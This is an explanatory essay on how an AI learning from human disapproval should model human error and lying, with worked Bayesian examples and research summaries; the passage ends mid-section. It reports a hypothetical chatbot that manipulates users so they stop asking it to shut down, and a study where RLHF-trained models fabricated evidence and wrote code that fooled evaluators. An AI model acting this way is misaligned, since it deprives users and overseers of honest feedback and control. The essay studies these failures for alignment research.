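# How hypotheses about human error and lying change what an AI should learn from disapproval

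## The problem and the arithmetic of a single disapproval

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from what they say, choose, approve or forbid, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. LessWrong's wiki entry *Value Learning* describes a learner that considers many possible sets of values, weights each by its likelihood, and acts on all of them together. It credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value".

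The reason to have an AI learn from disapproval is that people are poor at writing goals down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Its owner would object, and a robot that could learn from the objection would not need a perfect goal at the start.

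A disapproval is any signal that a person rejects an act or plan, such as a spoken "stop", a low rating or a press of the off switch. The natural reading of "stop", that the act was bad, assumes that the person understood what the machine was about to do, judged it correctly by their own values, and reported that judgement honestly. But people misunderstand plans, act on false beliefs, and occasionally refuse something they want because they expect a better offer.

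An AI that learns from disapproval needs an error model, which is an assumed probability of each verdict a person could give, given what they might truly value. Under the always-right hypothesis, the person disapproves exactly when the act is bad by their own values. Under the confusion hypothesis, the person means no harm, but their verdict often doesn't match their values because of noise, bias or false beliefs. Under the lying hypothesis, the person gives a verdict that differs from their real judgement in order to affect what the AI believes or does. The AI should learn something different from the same "stop" in each case, and simple arithmetic can show how different.

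### Inferring goals from behaviour

The oldest technical form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and searches for the reward function the person is optimising. The standard assumption is that the behaviour is optimal, or nearly so.

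Much of this work aims at imitation. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that an imitator can at best match the person it copies, and contrasts imitation with the more ambitious aim of learning a utility function that captures what humans care about and having an AI maximise it. An imitator can copy a person's errors and do no worse than the person did, but a system meant to do better has to decide which parts of the person's behaviour express values and which are mistakes.

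Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, a person who just makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches is a poor teacher, since good teaching involves explaining, pointing and correcting. They proposed a two-player game with a shared reward, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and most researchers now call an assistance game. Only the human knows the reward function, but the robot receives the same reward as the human, so it does well only by finding out what the human wants. At each step, the robot watches what the human does, updates its beliefs about the goal, and acts. They proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the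 world and the robot's current belief about the goal, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it formed that belief.

For years researchers could solve only toy versions of the problem, with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports work in an environment with roughly 10^400 possible goals. But handling more goals does not settle how the robot should interpret the human's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, stress that the robot's change of belief depends on both the action it saw and the human's entire policy, meaning what the human would have done under every other goal. The robot cannot fully observe that policy, so someone has to make an assumption about it.

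### Why feedback needs an error model

The robot cannot eventually drop the assumption, because no amount of observation is enough to work out both what the person wants and how reliable they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, bias and error. Even if the observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. To prove this, it is enough to pick the planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly the observed behaviour.

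Suppose a person says "stop" every time a household robot opens a window. They may want the windows shut and say what they want, have no preference about windows and say "stop" regardless, or want the windows open and reliably say the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann built formal versions of all three explanations (a greedy planner, an indifferent one and an anti-greedy one), and no observation could distinguish them. These resemble the always-right, confusion and lying hypotheses respectively, though a liar has a motive for saying the opposite and an anti-greedy planner does not.

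In terms of probability, the gap appears in a single formula. The chance of some behaviour, given a reward function, is a sum over planners:

P(behaviour | reward) = sum over planners of P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(planner)

The left-hand side cannot be calculated without the last factor, a prior belief about how people turn values into behaviour. Without that prior, feedback cannot raise or lower the probability of anything.

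Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, a usual response to results of this kind, does not work here. A full account of a human, with all their particular biases, is long, while the degenerate explanations are short. The explanation that reverses both the values and the planner is about as short as the true one, since it adds little more than two minus signs. This argument is looser than the first, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and they concede that the claim is false in some contrived languages. The first result does not depend on this argument.

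Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people often guess one another's wishes correctly. People also often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about how humans err. Those assumptions don't come from the behaviour people observe, so an engineer who builds a value learner has to supply a substitute.

In practice engineers do supply a hypothesis about human error, sometimes without much discussion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the preference model in common use fixes a person's reliability at a standard value (a coefficient of 1 in the model of noisy rationality, where people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones). *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns one reward function from several types of feedback, explicitly requires a formula for each type that gives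 the probability of the feedback under each candidate reward. Its experiments used synthetic feedback in simulated environments, so the formulas have not yet been tested on real people, whose judgements may be biased or inconsistent.

Interpreting a bare "stop" requires one more assumption, about what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat switching a robot off as a choice between pressing the button and leaving it alone. If the person leaves it alone, the robot finishes what it was doing, and if they press it, the robot does everything up to that moment and then nothing. On this reading, someone who presses the button has ranked the interrupted course of events above the completed one. The error model still determines how much confidence the ranking deserves.

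### Bayes' rule in odds form

Once there is an error model, the update follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The most convenient version for a single verdict uses odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. For an act that may be good or bad, and a person who has said "stop", the rule reads:

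odds of bad after "stop" = odds of bad before × P(stop | bad) / P(stop | good)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the disapproval is if the act is bad than if it is good. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a higher ratio makes "bad" more likely, and a lower one makes "good" more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes the same quantity for a medical test as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A person who objects to 95% of all proposals, good or bad, has a true positive rate of 95% but also a false positive rate of 95%, so their "stop" has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether the act is bad.

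A high likelihood ratio does not by itself make a claim probable, because the probability also depends on the prior odds. In the University of Dundee's *Doping posterior odds*, a worked example from forensic statistics, a positive drug test has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of doping. In the example, 2% of athletes dope, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. A positive test raises the odds to 19 to 49, which is a 28% chance that the athlete doped.

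The likelihood ratio depends on how the AI assumes the person behaves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. The person puts a block at the side, which is the only correct move for shape A and one of two equally good moves for shape B. If the robot assumes that the person builds efficiently, as though alone, the move has probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B, a ratio of 2 in favour of A. A robot that began with a probability of 1/4 for A ends with odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 0.4, and goes on to build B. Assuming a more rational builder does not help, because the ratio never rises above 2. If the robot assumes instead that the person chooses moves partly to inform it, the same move can settle which shape the person wants. The person is neither confused nor dishonest in this example, and the robot's two interpretations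 differ only in what it assumes about how the person chooses moves.

### One "stop" under three hypotheses

Suppose an assistant proposes an act to the person it serves, such as clearing a shelf of old papers. With probability 0.8, the act is good for the person and worth +1. With probability 0.2, it is bad and worth −2, because something on the shelf mattered. Doing nothing is worth 0. "Good" and "bad" are defined by the person's own values, which the assistant cannot see. Before it acts, the assistant describes its plan, and the person says "stop". The payoffs don't affect how this response changes the assistant's belief about whether the act is good, but they matter when it chooses what to do.

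If the person is always right, they never say "stop" to a good act and always say it to a bad one. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0, which is infinite, so the probability that the act is good falls from 0.8 to 0. It would fall to 0 from any prior short of complete certainty, even 0.999.

Now suppose the person is so confused that their verdict is a coin flip. They say "stop" with probability 0.5 whether the act is good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the act is good stays at 0.8. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) draws the same contrast between a robot that a person switches off for a reason and one that lightning strikes.

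The liar always knows whether the act is good, and reverses the verdict 90% of the time. "Stop" then has probability 0.9 if the act is good and 0.1 if it is bad, so the likelihood ratio of bad to good is 1/9. The prior odds of bad, 1 to 4, become 1 to 36, and the probability that the act is good rises to 36/37, or about 0.97. The assistant therefore takes the "stop" as encouragement. A liar who reverses nearly every verdict is very informative, more so than an honest person who guesses.

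The assistant heard the same word each time, and the answers 0, 0.8 and 0.97 differ only because the error model changed.

### Beliefs about the act and the person change together

A realistic assistant does not know what type of person it is dealing with. It might start with a probability of 0.5 that the person is always right, 0.4 that they are confused and 0.1 that they are lying, and assume that the quality of the act and the type of person are independent before anyone speaks. This gives six possible situations. Bayes' rule works for any number of situations. The assistant multiplies the prior probability of each one by the chance of hearing "stop" in it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

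| The person is | The act is | Prior | Chance of "stop" | Product | After "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always right | good | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always right | bad | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.267 |
| confused | good | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.428 |
| confused | bad | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.107 |
| lying | good | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.193 |
| lying | bad | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.374, the overall probability the assistant gave to hearing "stop". Adding the three "good" rows in the last column gives the new probability that the act is good, about 0.62. The overall likelihood ratio is 0.71 to 0.29, or about 2.4. The "stop" therefore counts against the act, but not enough to outweigh the assistant's earlier confidence that the act was good.

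Adding the rows by type of person shows that the assistant has learned about the person, as well as the papers, from one word. The probability that the person is always right has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.27. The probability of confusion has risen from 0.4 to 0.53, and the probability of lying has doubled from 0.1 to 0.20.

The assistant has to learn both, because the "stop" was surprising. It was 80% sure of the act, so it expected an always-right person to object only 20% of the time, the confused person half of the time, and the liar 74% of the time. When the objection came, each hypothesis became more or less probable depending on how likely an objection was under it.

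If the assistant had been undecided, giving the act a 0.5 probability of being good, "stop" would have been equally probable from all three types. Its trust in the person would not have changed, and the probability that the act was good would have fallen to 0.29. If it had started at 0.2, "stop" would have agreed with its suspicion that the act was bad, and its trust in the always-right hypothesis would have risen to 0.64. The more confident the assistant is that it is right, the more it attributes disagreement to the person, which becomes dangerous when an agent is nearly certain.

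People also seem to update their beliefs about a claim and its source together. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants short scenarios in which, for example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommends either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Participants gave more weight to claims from sources that seemed reliable, and they also revised their opinion of the source according to how expected the claim was. This supports the joint update as a description of how people ordinarily judge facts. It is weaker support for applying the update to values, because nobody can check whether a person really wanted the shelf cleared the way a doctor can check a claim about valium.

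Robots can make a similar inference from physical corrections. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot estimates how efficiently a person's push achieved its apparent aim, and uses that estimate to determine how much to learn from the push about the person's preferences. An inefficient push lowers the robot's estimate of the person's reliability, but the push may seem inefficient only because the robot's model does not represent what the person was trying to fix.

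The assistant should average the three answers, 0, 0.8 and 0.97, using its updated weights of 0.27, 0.53 and 0.20. This gives a probability of 0.62 that the act is good. If it used its original weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it would get 0.42 and wrongly judge the act more likely bad than good. It would be using the "stop" as evidence about the papers but not about the speaker.

The opposite mistake is to judge the three hypotheses by what they imply about the act. This can make lying look like the best hypothesis, because the assistant already thought the act was probably good, and lying would make it almost certainly good. But the 0.97 is calculated by assuming that the person is lying, so it doesn't support that assumption. The support comes from the 0.74 probability that a liar would say "stop", and in the example this is not enough to offset the low prior, so lying remains the least probable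 of the three. An assistant that chose the error model under which its own plan looked best would have no reason to listen to anyone's disapproval.

Some pairs of situations also produce identical verdicts, so an assistant cannot distinguish them by the verdict. A perfectly honest person who dislikes the act and a perfectly consistent liar who likes it both always say "stop". *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this symmetry in a system that learns one reward function and a separate trust value for each rater, where a negative trust value means that the system reads the rater's judgements in reverse. Flipping the sign of the reward and every trust value at once leaves the fit to the data unchanged. The method chooses the sign by assuming that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones, and it chose correctly about 99% of the time in synthetic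 tests where that was true. An assistant that hears from only one person has no majority to rely on, so it must use its prior weights to choose between the two explanations.

Whatever the weights, an assistant that expects every possible answer to lower its trust has made an arithmetic mistake. If the person had said "go ahead", the probability of a good act would have risen to 0.91 and trust in the always-right hypothesis to 0.64. The average of each belief over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, equals its starting value, which is 0.8 for the good act and 0.5 for the always-right hypothesis.

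The three types are still linked after the "stop", in that the assistant's opinion of the act now depends on its opinion of the person. Suppose a friend vouches for the person, and the assistant becomes certain that the person is never wrong about such things. The probability that the act is good must then drop immediately from 0.62 to 0, although nobody has said anything new about the papers.

The weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 are only illustrative, and so is the sharp division into types. It is more realistic to place people on a scale by how often their verdicts are correct. The always-right person sits at 1, the coin-flipper at 0.5 and the liar of the example at 0.1. Most real people fall between these points and move along the scale with the subject, their mood and what they stand to gain. For a single verdict, the mixture is equivalent to one person who is right 71% of the time, because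 the three accuracies average 0.71 under the prior weights. After a surprising "stop", the assistant would still expect a person with a known accuracy of 71% to be right 71% of the time, but under the mixture it expects the next verdict, on an unrelated act, to be correct with a probability of only about 0.55.

Real errors may also be asymmetrical. A cautious person might stop 90% of bad acts and 30% of good ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which in the example would lower the probability that the act is good to 0.57. Modeling this person's errors takes two numbers, while each pure type needed only one, and both numbers may change with the stakes.

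## Treating the person as always right

The simplest error model assumes that people make no errors. But the idea that people are always right about their own values can mean three different things, and an assistant should treat a mistaken "stop" differently under each.

### Three meanings of "always right"

On the strongest reading of the claim that a person is always right, their verdict defines what is good or bad for them, so it cannot be wrong. On a weaker reading, people have values apart from their verdicts, and their verdicts always reflect those values accurately. The always-right hypothesis in the shelf example used this weaker reading. On the weakest reading, people would report their values correctly under good conditions, with enough time and full information, even if their verdicts today are mistaken.

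Suppose the person who said "stop" had misheard, and thought the assistant meant to shred the papers rather than store them. If verdicts define values, clearing the shelf was bad for this person as soon as they objected. If verdicts report values without error, the assistant has to conclude that the person would have objected to storage too. But if the verdict that counts is the one they would give under good conditions, the "stop" is only evidence of that verdict, and the assistant needs an error model to judge how strong the evidence is. Someone can hold this third view, the weakest of the three, and still expect many real verdicts to be wrong.

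In the post *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values. Charlie Steiner disagreed in the comments, and Sophie Bridgers replied for the group. They meant that an act cannot be in line with human values if no human would endorse it, even under the best conditions. They did not mean that people picked at random describe or apply their values well. Bridgers called that a matter of empirical accuracy, which can suffer from time pressure, lack of expertise and poor incentives. She conceded that "accuracy" might be a misleading word, and suggested saying that humans are by definition the source of information about human values.

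This position combines the strongest reading's idea that human judgment defines what is right with the weakest reading's requirement that the judgment be made under good conditions. A particular "stop" can therefore still be a mistake. The position also concerns what any human would endorse, so it doesn't settle how much weight one person's objection to one plan should get.

Steiner accepted that humans are the source, but he doubted the plan to improve the conditions until people become accurate. People are inconsistent even in settings most of us would call neutral, and their conclusions shift with what they happened to read and how someone framed the arguments. Some people may also see their snap judgements as an important part of who they are. He would rather have an AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. His objection is strongest where two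 equally good sets of conditions would lead the same person to opposite verdicts, because there is then no single thing the person "would say". It matters less for someone who misheard the plan, since almost any improvement in the conditions would correct the mistake.

### Why a designer might assume it anyway

An AI can learn quickly from a person who never errs. Each yes or no can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions are enough to pick one set of values out of 1,000. If the person answers wrongly at random 5% of the time, the information-theoretic minimum is about 14 questions on average, and at 25% it is about 53.

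An assistant that thinks the person may be confused can respond to a surprising "stop" by trusting the person less, as the assistant in the shelf example did. If it is certain that the person is always right, it must change its mind about the act instead. A designer who worries more about an AI that ignores corrections than about one that obeys too many might therefore accept that the assumption will teach it some wrong lessons.

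The best case for giving humans the last word does not require them to be right. Steiner argued that a committee of people who review an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's answer and use that as its feedback. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. He added that real committees are easier to manipulate than a rule inside the AI's own decision-making. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. Checking would require some form of human input, and would have to be repeated because values change and systems drift. An AI that predicted human values perfectly might also deceive people, or behave differently in use than it did in training. They accepted that human input could become more limited after a successful evaluation, and their argument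 was more about training, evaluation and monitoring than about real-time decisions.

I think this gives an AI a reason to keep asking people, since its claim to know better is hard to check without them. It doesn't seem to prove that people are reliable.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved that human authority can be safe even when people object far too often. The person's expected utility is never negative if three conditions hold. The AI always shuts down when the person asks. The person is vigilant, meaning that they ask whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue would be worse in expectation than shutting it down. And shutting down does no harm on average. The person may stop any number of good plans, so the proof needs only one part of the always-right hypothesis, that the person never lets a bad plan through. That part is demanding, because the AI must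 ensure with probability 1 that the person stays vigilant. Carey and Everitt admit that their definition of vigilance relies on the person's true utility function, which the AI does not have.

### The cost of a single slip

Under the always-right hypothesis, the assistant gives probability zero to any set of values that conflicts with a verdict, as in the shelf example. Zero times anything is zero, so no later evidence can bring those values back. If the verdict was a slip, the assistant has permanently ruled out the person's actual values.

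Even a careful person is likely to make a mistake soon. If someone is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the probability that they give 20 correct verdicts in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The probability of at least one mistake is therefore about 64%.

The assistant's beliefs after a mistaken verdict depend on which sets of values it considers. Suppose someone wants old papers put in storage. They approve this 19 times, then mishear the plan one Tuesday and say "stop". Because the assistant treats every verdict as correct, it must now rule out "wants old papers stored". If none of the approvals fell on a Tuesday, "wants old papers stored, except on Tuesdays" fits all 20 verdicts, and an assistant that considered this rule can learn the error as a value. If nothing it considered fits, every product in Bayes' rule is zero, so the rule requires dividing by zero and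 leaves the assistant with no beliefs to act on. Considering more sets of values makes this breakdown rarer, but it also gives the assistant more ways to mistake an error for a preference.

The person can't easily repair the damage. If they explain that they misheard, they contradict a verdict that the assistant regards as certain. An assistant that treats verdicts as the definition of values can accept the new statement only by deciding that the person's values changed in between, so it never learns that people mishear things.

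If the AI allows even a 1% chance of a slip, the mistaken "stop" doesn't reduce the correct rule's probability to zero. It shifts the odds by a factor of 99 towards the Tuesday rule, and one approval on a later Tuesday reverses that shift.

### When changing the verdict counts as success

Slips are accidents, but an AI can also affect what people say. Carey and Everitt describe a highly competent chatbot, trained to maximise the time that people spend with it, which may be able to steer a conversation so that the person doesn't ask it to stop. In Carey and Everitt's formal version, *l* is 1 if the person values talking to the chatbot and 0 if they don't, with equal probability. The person's request *h* is 1 for "continue" and 0 for "shut down". The chatbot chooses whether to manipulate (*m* = 1) or not (*m* = 0), and the request follows the rule

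h = m ⊕ l

where ⊕ means "exclusive or". Without manipulation the request equals the person's values, and with manipulation it is the reverse. The person gets +1 if the chatbot keeps running and they value it, −1 if it keeps running and they don't, and 0 if it shuts down.

The table compares the person's real average utility with the score the chatbot would receive if the request defined what was good. The last row assumes the chatbot can tell in advance who will ask it to stop.

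| What the chatbot does | Real average utility | Score if requests define values |
|---|---|---|
| leaves people alone and obeys | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| reverses every request and obeys | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| reverses every request and does the opposite | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| reverses only requests to stop, and obeys | 0 | 1 |

The last policy is the best possible by the second measure, and twice as good as honest obedience. Everyone asks the chatbot to continue, and it does. But half of them don't value the conversation and would have left if the chatbot had not interfered.

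More feedback may not lead an AI to stop treating the person as always right. The hypothesis that feedback defines a person's values can predict feedback very well because it fits the misreports too. The hypothesis that the person has values separate from the feedback, and sometimes misreports them, is closer to the truth but may predict feedback no better. And if feedback defines values, even feedback that the AI has manipulated reveals a legitimate preference. To reject the hypothesis that feedback defines values, an AI would need another kind of evidence, such as people's corrections to how it interprets feedback.

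There is a good argument that a standard Bayesian value learner will not manipulate people. The person's values are fixed before the AI acts, and their feedback depends on those values. If the AI believes the person is perfectly reliable, it expects their feedback to match those values whatever it does. It therefore believes it can't change the feedback and has no reason to try. If it discovers that it can, it will know that an answer it caused the person to give is not evidence about their values. The incentive to manipulate appears when a designer makes the values depend on what the AI does, or tells the AI to accept the person's statements at face value instead of giving it a model of what leads the person to make them.

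The defence removes the AI's motive to change what people say, but an AI that wrongly believes people are reliable can still do much the same harm. Suppose that whenever their manager is in the room, employees tell an office assistant that they are happy, whether or not they are. An assistant that is sure they never misreport will conclude that they enjoy the manager's company, and may start inviting the manager to everything. It then seeks out the circumstances in which people misreport, without trying to influence their answers.

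A correct model of manipulation also does not guarantee that an AI will leave people alone. The chatbot that manipulates people into reversing every request, then does the opposite of what they ask, serves their original values as well as the honest one does. Carey and Everitt object that it takes away the person's control. If the person wants to be obeyed, their expected utility under this policy is −1, worse than the 0 they would get from shutting the chatbot down. In another example, with three possible preferences, manipulation distorts the person's report. An AI with a correct model of the distortion can decode the report and do slightly better than it would by leaving the person alone. If its model is wrong, the expected utility is −2/3. Leaving the person alone and following their report gives 2/3 whether or not the model is correct.

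All of this assumes that people have fixed values for manipulation to distort. Stuart Armstrong questions that in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), an essay on whether an AI can be helpful while keeping its user in control. He imagines a valet whose billionaire employer wants to leave money to a good charity but has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, animals, or the employer's own community, and each choice would fit the employer's existing values while shaping their later ones. Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden tactics wouldn't help much if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation.

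Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he would not want an AI to steer his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. If he asked the AI what it was trying to achieve, it would have to stop or tell an outright lie. Another commenter imagined an AI that answers every question honestly but has a biased understanding of moral philosophy. It could persuade the user of something wrong, and the user would then have no objection for the AI to learn from. Christiano agreed that the AI should answer to the user as they are now, and that their values can change. He wanted the AI to influence them only in the way the user wants, and did not expect it to eliminate moral error. The idea of a verdict under good conditions faces the same difficulty, because an AI that supplies the full information has to choose what to present first.

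### Training on approval

Developers can create the same incentive without taking a position on what defines a person's values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. An output that people approve by mistake earns as much reward as one that deserves approval.

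Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this kind of training affects the people who judge the outputs. They used two small language models, with about seven billion parameters each, so their figures describe an early case rather than current systems. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the questions, they ran the training twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For the programs, they had too little human feedback to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

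They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after the training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. The outputs were barely more correct after the training, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
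|---|---|---|
| questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin flip, so an AI that treated those verdicts as always right would have learned more falsehoods than truths from them. Disapproval also became rarer for wrong answers, where it was most needed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators rejected 59% of them before the training and 35% after it.

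Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had made less effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. In the most informative check, models were trained on actual correctness instead. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

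After training on the flawed rewards, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and was easier to recognise as wrong. These changes don't require an intention to deceive, because training makes whatever earns reward more common.

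The time limits probably matter a lot. For the reading questions, groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. That part of the experiment therefore compared hurried human judgements with unhurried ones, and training on approval increased the disagreement between them. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time allowed or the evaluators' skill. They also asked only whether an answer was correct or incorrect, so richer feedback might be more reliable.

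More recent work has measured how often ordinary raters err, though without training a model on their approval. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the paper accompanying the Google DeepMind post, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The raters agreed with labels from high-quality human raters 75.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. At 75.1%, a person has about a 0.3% chance of making 20 judgments without an error.

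Jain and colleagues also tried to improve the conditions for human raters. An AI rater was right 87.7% of the time overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the human majority. Giving those sentences to people, along with search results and quoted evidence, raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. When the raters also saw the AI's explanation, label and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As raters improved with practice, the search results and evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

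## Allowing for random mistakes and false beliefs

The smallest change to the always-right hypothesis is to let people make random mistakes. Suppose the person in the shelf example gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, whatever the act, and each mistake is independent of the others. They say "stop" to 80% of bad acts and 20% of good ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The assistant was 80% sure that clearing the shelf is good, so the prior odds that it is bad were 1 to 4. Hearing "stop" makes the odds even, and the probability that clearing the shelf is good falls from 0.8 to 0.5, because the person's verdict is as reliable as the assistant was confident.

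Independent mistakes matter less as more people give their judgment. If two more equally accurate people also say "stop", the ratios multiply to 64, and the probability that the act is good falls to about 0.06. But if all three people read the same misleading label on the shelf, the second and third objections add almost no evidence to the first, and an assistant that multiplies the ratios anyway will be far too confident.

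### Noisy rationality

A flat accuracy of 80% ignores the stakes, although most people take more care over selling a house than over choosing biscuits. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, makes the error rate depend on what a mistake would cost. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value to the person. When the choice is between "stop", worth 0, and letting an act worth U go ahead, the formula is:

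P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(βU))

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they flip a coin, and as β grows they approach the person who is always right. In the shelf example, where a good act is worth +1 and a bad one −2, the formula gives these results:

| β | "Stop" if the act is good | "Stop" if the act is bad | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a good act after "stop" |
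|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 21 | 0.16 |

At β = 1, the person wrongly stops the good act 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time, because the second mistake loses twice as much value. β can be interpreted only once the unit of value is fixed. With payoffs of +10 and −20 and the same β, the formula would describe someone who almost never errs.

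Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. They then take the most random pattern of choices that fits this assumption. A larger shortfall gives a lower β. Noisy rationality is therefore a reasonable default for an engineer who knows roughly how badly people choose but nothing else about their mistakes.

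In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide the value by β instead of multiplying by it, so their β measures noise. Zero means perfect rationality, and infinity means random choice. A β of 3 in the table above is 1/3 in their notation. They describe noisily rational people as occasionally making wrong decisions, in "unimportant" situations.

That description of people is an assumption, and it fails when a serious harm is hard to notice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shelf holds the only copy of a will, which would make clearing it worth −10, and that clearing it is otherwise worth +1. The person says "go ahead". With β = 1, the formula implies that they would approve only about 1 time in 22,000 if the will were there, so the assistant's probability of disaster drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1.6 million. But suppose that half the time they have forgotten the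 will and judge the shelf as if it held only old papers. The correct probability after their approval is then about 1 in 200. Because the formula doesn't allow for such oversights, the worse the possible harm, the more the person's approval lowers the assistant's estimate of its probability.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model around this problem. It assumes that the attention people pay varies from one comparison to the next, and that the log-odds of preferring one option to another follow this rule:

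log-odds = default + attention × real difference in value

The default is a pull towards one answer for reasons unrelated to its real value, such as a liking for familiar formats. People can split evenly between two options because the options are about equally good, or because nobody notices a large difference between them. Under noisy rationality with a single β, an even split always implies that the options are about equally good.

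Errors of this kind can corrupt a ranking even when most people get every comparison right. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People prefer A to B and A to C by the same slim margin, but the difference between B and C is easy to see, so B beats C by a margin five times as large. The standard method has to fit all three margins with one score per item, and B's large margin over C raises its score above A's. More data of the same kind does not help, because with suitable defaults any set of values fits the observed choices. This problem is closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners.

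Xing looked for signs of varying attention in Chatbot Arena votes. If every model had one score and votes otherwise varied only by chance, inconsistent cycles should have accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in win rates. They accounted for 4.2%, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. But the gap was small, and it shrank when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling votes from many users and prompts could also have caused it.

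A second dataset came from an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same objective difference varied by a factor of six. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. So response time may indicate how big a difference someone perceives, which a single verdict barely does. But judging angles is very different from judging what one values, and people may also be slow for other reasons.

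### Judging the wrong act

A person with a false belief may judge well but be judging a different act from the one proposed. Suppose an assistant proposes to delete duplicate files from someone's computer, and the person says "stop" because they mistake the duplicates for the originals.

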